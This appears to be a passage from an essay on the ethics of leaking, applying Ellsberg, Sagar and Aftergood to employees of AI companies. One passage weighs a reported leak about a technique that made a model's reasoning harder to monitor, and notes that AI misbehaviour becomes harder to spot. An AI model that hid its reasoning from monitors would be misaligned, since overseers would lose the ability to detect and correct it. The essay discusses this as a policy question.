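Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, reminded Ellsberg of those four volumes in an email exchange (Ellsberg and Aftergood, 2013). Like Ellsberg, Aftergood wanted far less secrecy, but he thought people could disagree in good faith about what to keep secret. He also thought a leaker may not know enough to see who will get hurt, and gave the example of WikiLeaks, which published the names of Afghans who had helped American forces, exposing them to Taliban revenge.

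The political scientist Rahul Sagar would keep leaking illegal for a similar reason. In *Live and Let Leak* (2014), a review of Sagar's book, the press critic Jack Shafer explains that Sagar thinks no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. Leaks are also hard to judge afterwards. In *Creaky Leviathan* (2013), Sagar suggests that Snowden's disclosures may have helped China protect its plans for the South China Sea. Governments usually keep such damage secret, so the public can see a leak's benefits more easily than its harms.

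Yet Sagar believes a democracy needs some leaks. Congress relies on the executive branch for information and investigates well mainly after a leak, according to a review in a CIA journal (CIA, *Secrets and Leaks*). Aftergood (2014, *Secrets and Leaks*) objects that Sagar dismisses official remedies too quickly. Between 1996 and 2012, a panel inside the executive branch fully overturned agencies' secrecy decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41%.

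No such panel oversees AI companies, which strengthens the case for leaking from them. Most of the proof of Eisenhower's predelegation comes from declassified government papers. A court can demand a company's records in a lawsuit, but no archive will release them after thirty years, so historians might never find out if an AI company hid something comparable today.

### Why governments put up with leaks

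David Pozen argues that senior officials tolerate leaks partly because they plant information in the press themselves. If the government punished every genuine leak, readers would realise that senior officials had planted any disclosure that went unpunished.

Sagar doubts this, because informed observers can often guess who planted a story by asking who benefits from it. He thinks the government is more constrained than Pozen suggests. If prosecutors routinely demanded reporters' records, leakers would go to foreign publishers, and a crackdown would anger the press and much of the public. Pozen's theory works well for leaks by senior officials, but Sagar better explains why damaging leaks by junior staff go unpunished.

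A company can dismiss a suspected leaker without convincing a jury or revealing secrets in open court, so neither explanation should reassure AI staff. OpenAI has dismissed at least four researchers since 2024 for allegedly mishandling information, and all four dispute its account.

### Conditions for a justified leak

Sagar would keep the laws against leaking, but he thinks an official may be morally justified in breaking them under five conditions, which Aftergood quotes. The leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, not threaten public safety disproportionately, and be as limited as possible. The leaker should also act openly unless the wrongdoing is gross. According to New Statesman (2013), Sagar's ideal whistleblower would go to their boss before going to the press. Delmas calls leaking "political vigilantism" but would also accept it if the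 leaker shows restraint and reveals something the public ought to know.

Private companies have no public authority to abuse, so a test that covers them must be based on grave danger instead. The table applies such a test to three cases. The AI case is a leak that The Information published in September 2026 about a technique that supposedly made the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor.

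| Condition | Ellsberg's nuclear papers | Vanunu's disclosure | The Astra leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave danger | Yes: a plan that would kill hundreds of millions | Arguable: a large secret arsenal, but no sign of imminent use | Plausible: misbehaviour by an AI system becomes harder to spot |
| Good evidence | Partly: mostly his own notes | Yes: photographs and details that experts checked | Partly: a news report, but OpenAI conceded that Astra was harder to monitor |
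| Internal channels had failed | Largely: the White House knew of the dangers, and predelegation continued | Unclear: the government had chosen the policy itself | Unclear: other staff were still trying to get limits agreed |
| No more revealed than needed | Unclear: the notes may have exposed weak points in US command | No: technical details of weapons production | Doubtful: rivals might copy the technique |
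| Leaker acted openly | He expected to stand trial | Yes | No |

Ellsberg's papers come closest to passing the test. He would have needed to remove details that could help an attacker, and his handling of the four volumes suggests he might have. Vanunu had the best evidence, but he could have proved that the arsenal existed while revealing less about how Israel made it.

The case for the Astra leak is the weakest. Tomek Korbak and his two dismissed colleagues said the leak had set back their own work on the problem. The leaker may have had good reasons and may have tried other routes first, but an anonymous source cannot easily show this. Sagar's exception for anonymity would not apply either, because making a model harder to monitor is risky but not gross wrongdoing.

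The demand that leakers identify themselves may be too strict, though. Ellsberg lost his profession after he publicly accepted responsibility for leaking the Pentagon Papers, and an AI employee who leaked openly would almost certainly lose their job the same day. Shafer found Sagar's conditions too restrictive as a whole. Aftergood, however, thought that the Pentagon Papers had much more effect because Ellsberg accepted responsibility.

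### Documents and forecasts

Michael Ellsberg, who edited his father's books, told Shapira that AI company staff have a duty to warn the public if their employer's internal estimates show much more danger than its leaders admit. He compares this to the Vietnam War, which officials defended in public while privately doubting it.

A company's internal estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be worth leaking even if it later proved wrong, because it would show what the company believed when it reassured people. Daniel Kokotajlo's 70% estimate of catastrophe was a personal forecast, so it didn't show what OpenAI believed.

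The argument only works if leaders are hiding what they believe, but many AI company leaders are fairly open about the general danger. Michael Ellsberg himself said that Elon Musk had been very vocal about it, and that a 10% chance of human extinction was a fairly common estimate in the field. President Johnson, by contrast, denied that predelegation existed. AI leaks are therefore likely to be most useful when they reveal something specific that the company has kept secret, such as a failed test or a break-in.

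Michael Ellsberg also pointed out that almost nobody gained from the Vietnam War, whereas people already benefit from AI. Proof of a future danger may not persuade them to give up a product they like. He urged worried staff to resign and speak out. His father advised staying and collecting documents, which would do more to supply the evidence that many AI warnings lack, though copying company records could lead to a lawsuit.

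### Promises, prison and money

Ellsberg argued that his oath to the US Constitution overrode his secrecy agreements. AI staff swear no such oath, so they cannot use this argument. But their promise of silence also carries less weight, because a non-disclosure agreement mainly protects a company's business, while an elected government can at least claim that it classifies information to defend the country. Nuclear insiders and AI staff both still have the ordinary duty to warn others of serious danger.

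AI staff also usually risk money rather than prison. The American Constitution Society (2017) was already worried about the growing number of Espionage Act cases against leakers. Most OpenAI staff instead stand to lose large future payouts, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out. Losing millions of dollars is a serious sacrifice, but if many lives are at stake, it is a weaker excuse for silence than the risk of prison.

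### One government, several companies

The president and the military were hiding nuclear dangers that only they could fix. Governments have authority over AI companies, so an employee can look for an official who is independent of the company. This weakens the case for going straight to a journalist, but only if the official can act. In California, it is uncertain whether an official can do so when the company has broken no law.

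Competition also makes it harder to predict what a leak will achieve. Ellsberg's notes would have put pressure on the one government that owned the war plan. A leak that slows down one AI company may send its customers and researchers to a less careful competitor. A leak may also punish honesty, because a company that records its doubts gives its staff more to leak.

AI systems also change much faster than the nuclear plans did. Ellsberg's notes on predelegation were still topical more than ten years after he made them. The Astra leak appeared in September 2026, and OpenAI had released the model's successor by mid-November. An AI employee who waited as long as Ellsberg did would be describing a system that nobody uses any more. "Don't wait" is therefore even better advice for AI staff, but managers need some time to respond before anyone can fairly say internal channels have failed.

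### Would leaks help rivals or weapon makers?

Depending on what it contains, a leak could give a competitor a valuable method or help someone build a weapon. It is hard to imagine a good reason to leak a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can take them back once others have copied them. Disclosing test results can be safer. For example, Saunders could warn the Senate about OpenAI's o1 model and biological threats without explaining how to create one.

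Security weaknesses are harder to handle, because a public warning may reach thieves before the company fixes the problem. An employee should usually report a weakness to somebody who can get it fixed, and publish later if nothing is done. Leaking a training technique mostly does commercial harm, which fades as methods change. But if the technique makes models harder to monitor, the leak could spread it to other companies.

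Disclosures can also keep technology away from rivals. Smugglers have taken AI chips to China in breach of American export controls, and Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower programme could alert officials to more of these cases.

### Would companies shut safety staff out?

In 1974 a Harvard professor asked the incoming freshmen how many admired what Ellsberg had done, and nearly all raised their hands. When he asked how many would hire Ellsberg, very few raised their hands. Ellsberg, a friend of the professor, told the story in his essay and admitted that the students' caution had a realistic basis, because an employer could not know what he might reveal next.

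Sagar says that sources of information dried up after Chelsea Manning leaked US diplomatic cables. AI companies could react to leaks in a similar way, by giving safety researchers less access or putting fewer doubts in writing. This is a strong objection to leaks by safety staff in particular, because the public depends on them to notice dangers.

Leaks may lead AI companies to shut out their safety staff, but a company that did so would be less likely to find faults before its customers or a regulator did. And if researchers can keep their access only by never telling anyone outside, the public benefits only from the changes they can persuade the company to make. Ellsberg accepted that his example might encourage people with poorer judgment to leak, but he thought it far more dangerous that hardly anyone would follow it. In 2010 he counted only two very large leaks in forty years. AI companies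 have more reason to shut people out after leaks of technical methods than after leaks about hidden incidents, so leakers can reduce the risk of lost access by choosing carefully what they reveal.

### Telling someone other than the public

An employee can often avoid these harms by telling fewer people. A lawyer can explain what a contract forbids and help the employee describe the danger without revealing technical secrets, but cannot make a model safer. Officials and outside evaluators may be able to investigate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that clear reporting procedures can make companies more accountable while limiting the exposure of trade secrets.

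*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how employees could tell inspectors that a company or country may be violating an agreement, without revealing technical secrets. The two sides would settle in advance what employees may tell the inspectors. Employees could describe a suspected violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. The two sides could also agree on the questions inspectors may ask, so that the company would notice if they were trying to learn its technical secrets. AI companies could adopt similar rules for evaluators such as METR without waiting for a treaty.

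Ellsberg also tried a more limited disclosure first, giving the Pentagon Papers to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1969. The public did not see them until he went to the newspapers in 1971. He still wanted Congress to protect people who privately gave classified information to its committees, and to grant immunity to those who revealed crimes to the press. AI staff could reasonably follow the same order, going first to an official or evaluator who has the power to act, then to the press if that fails. But an employee worried about a model due for release next week can't wait two years for a committee to act.
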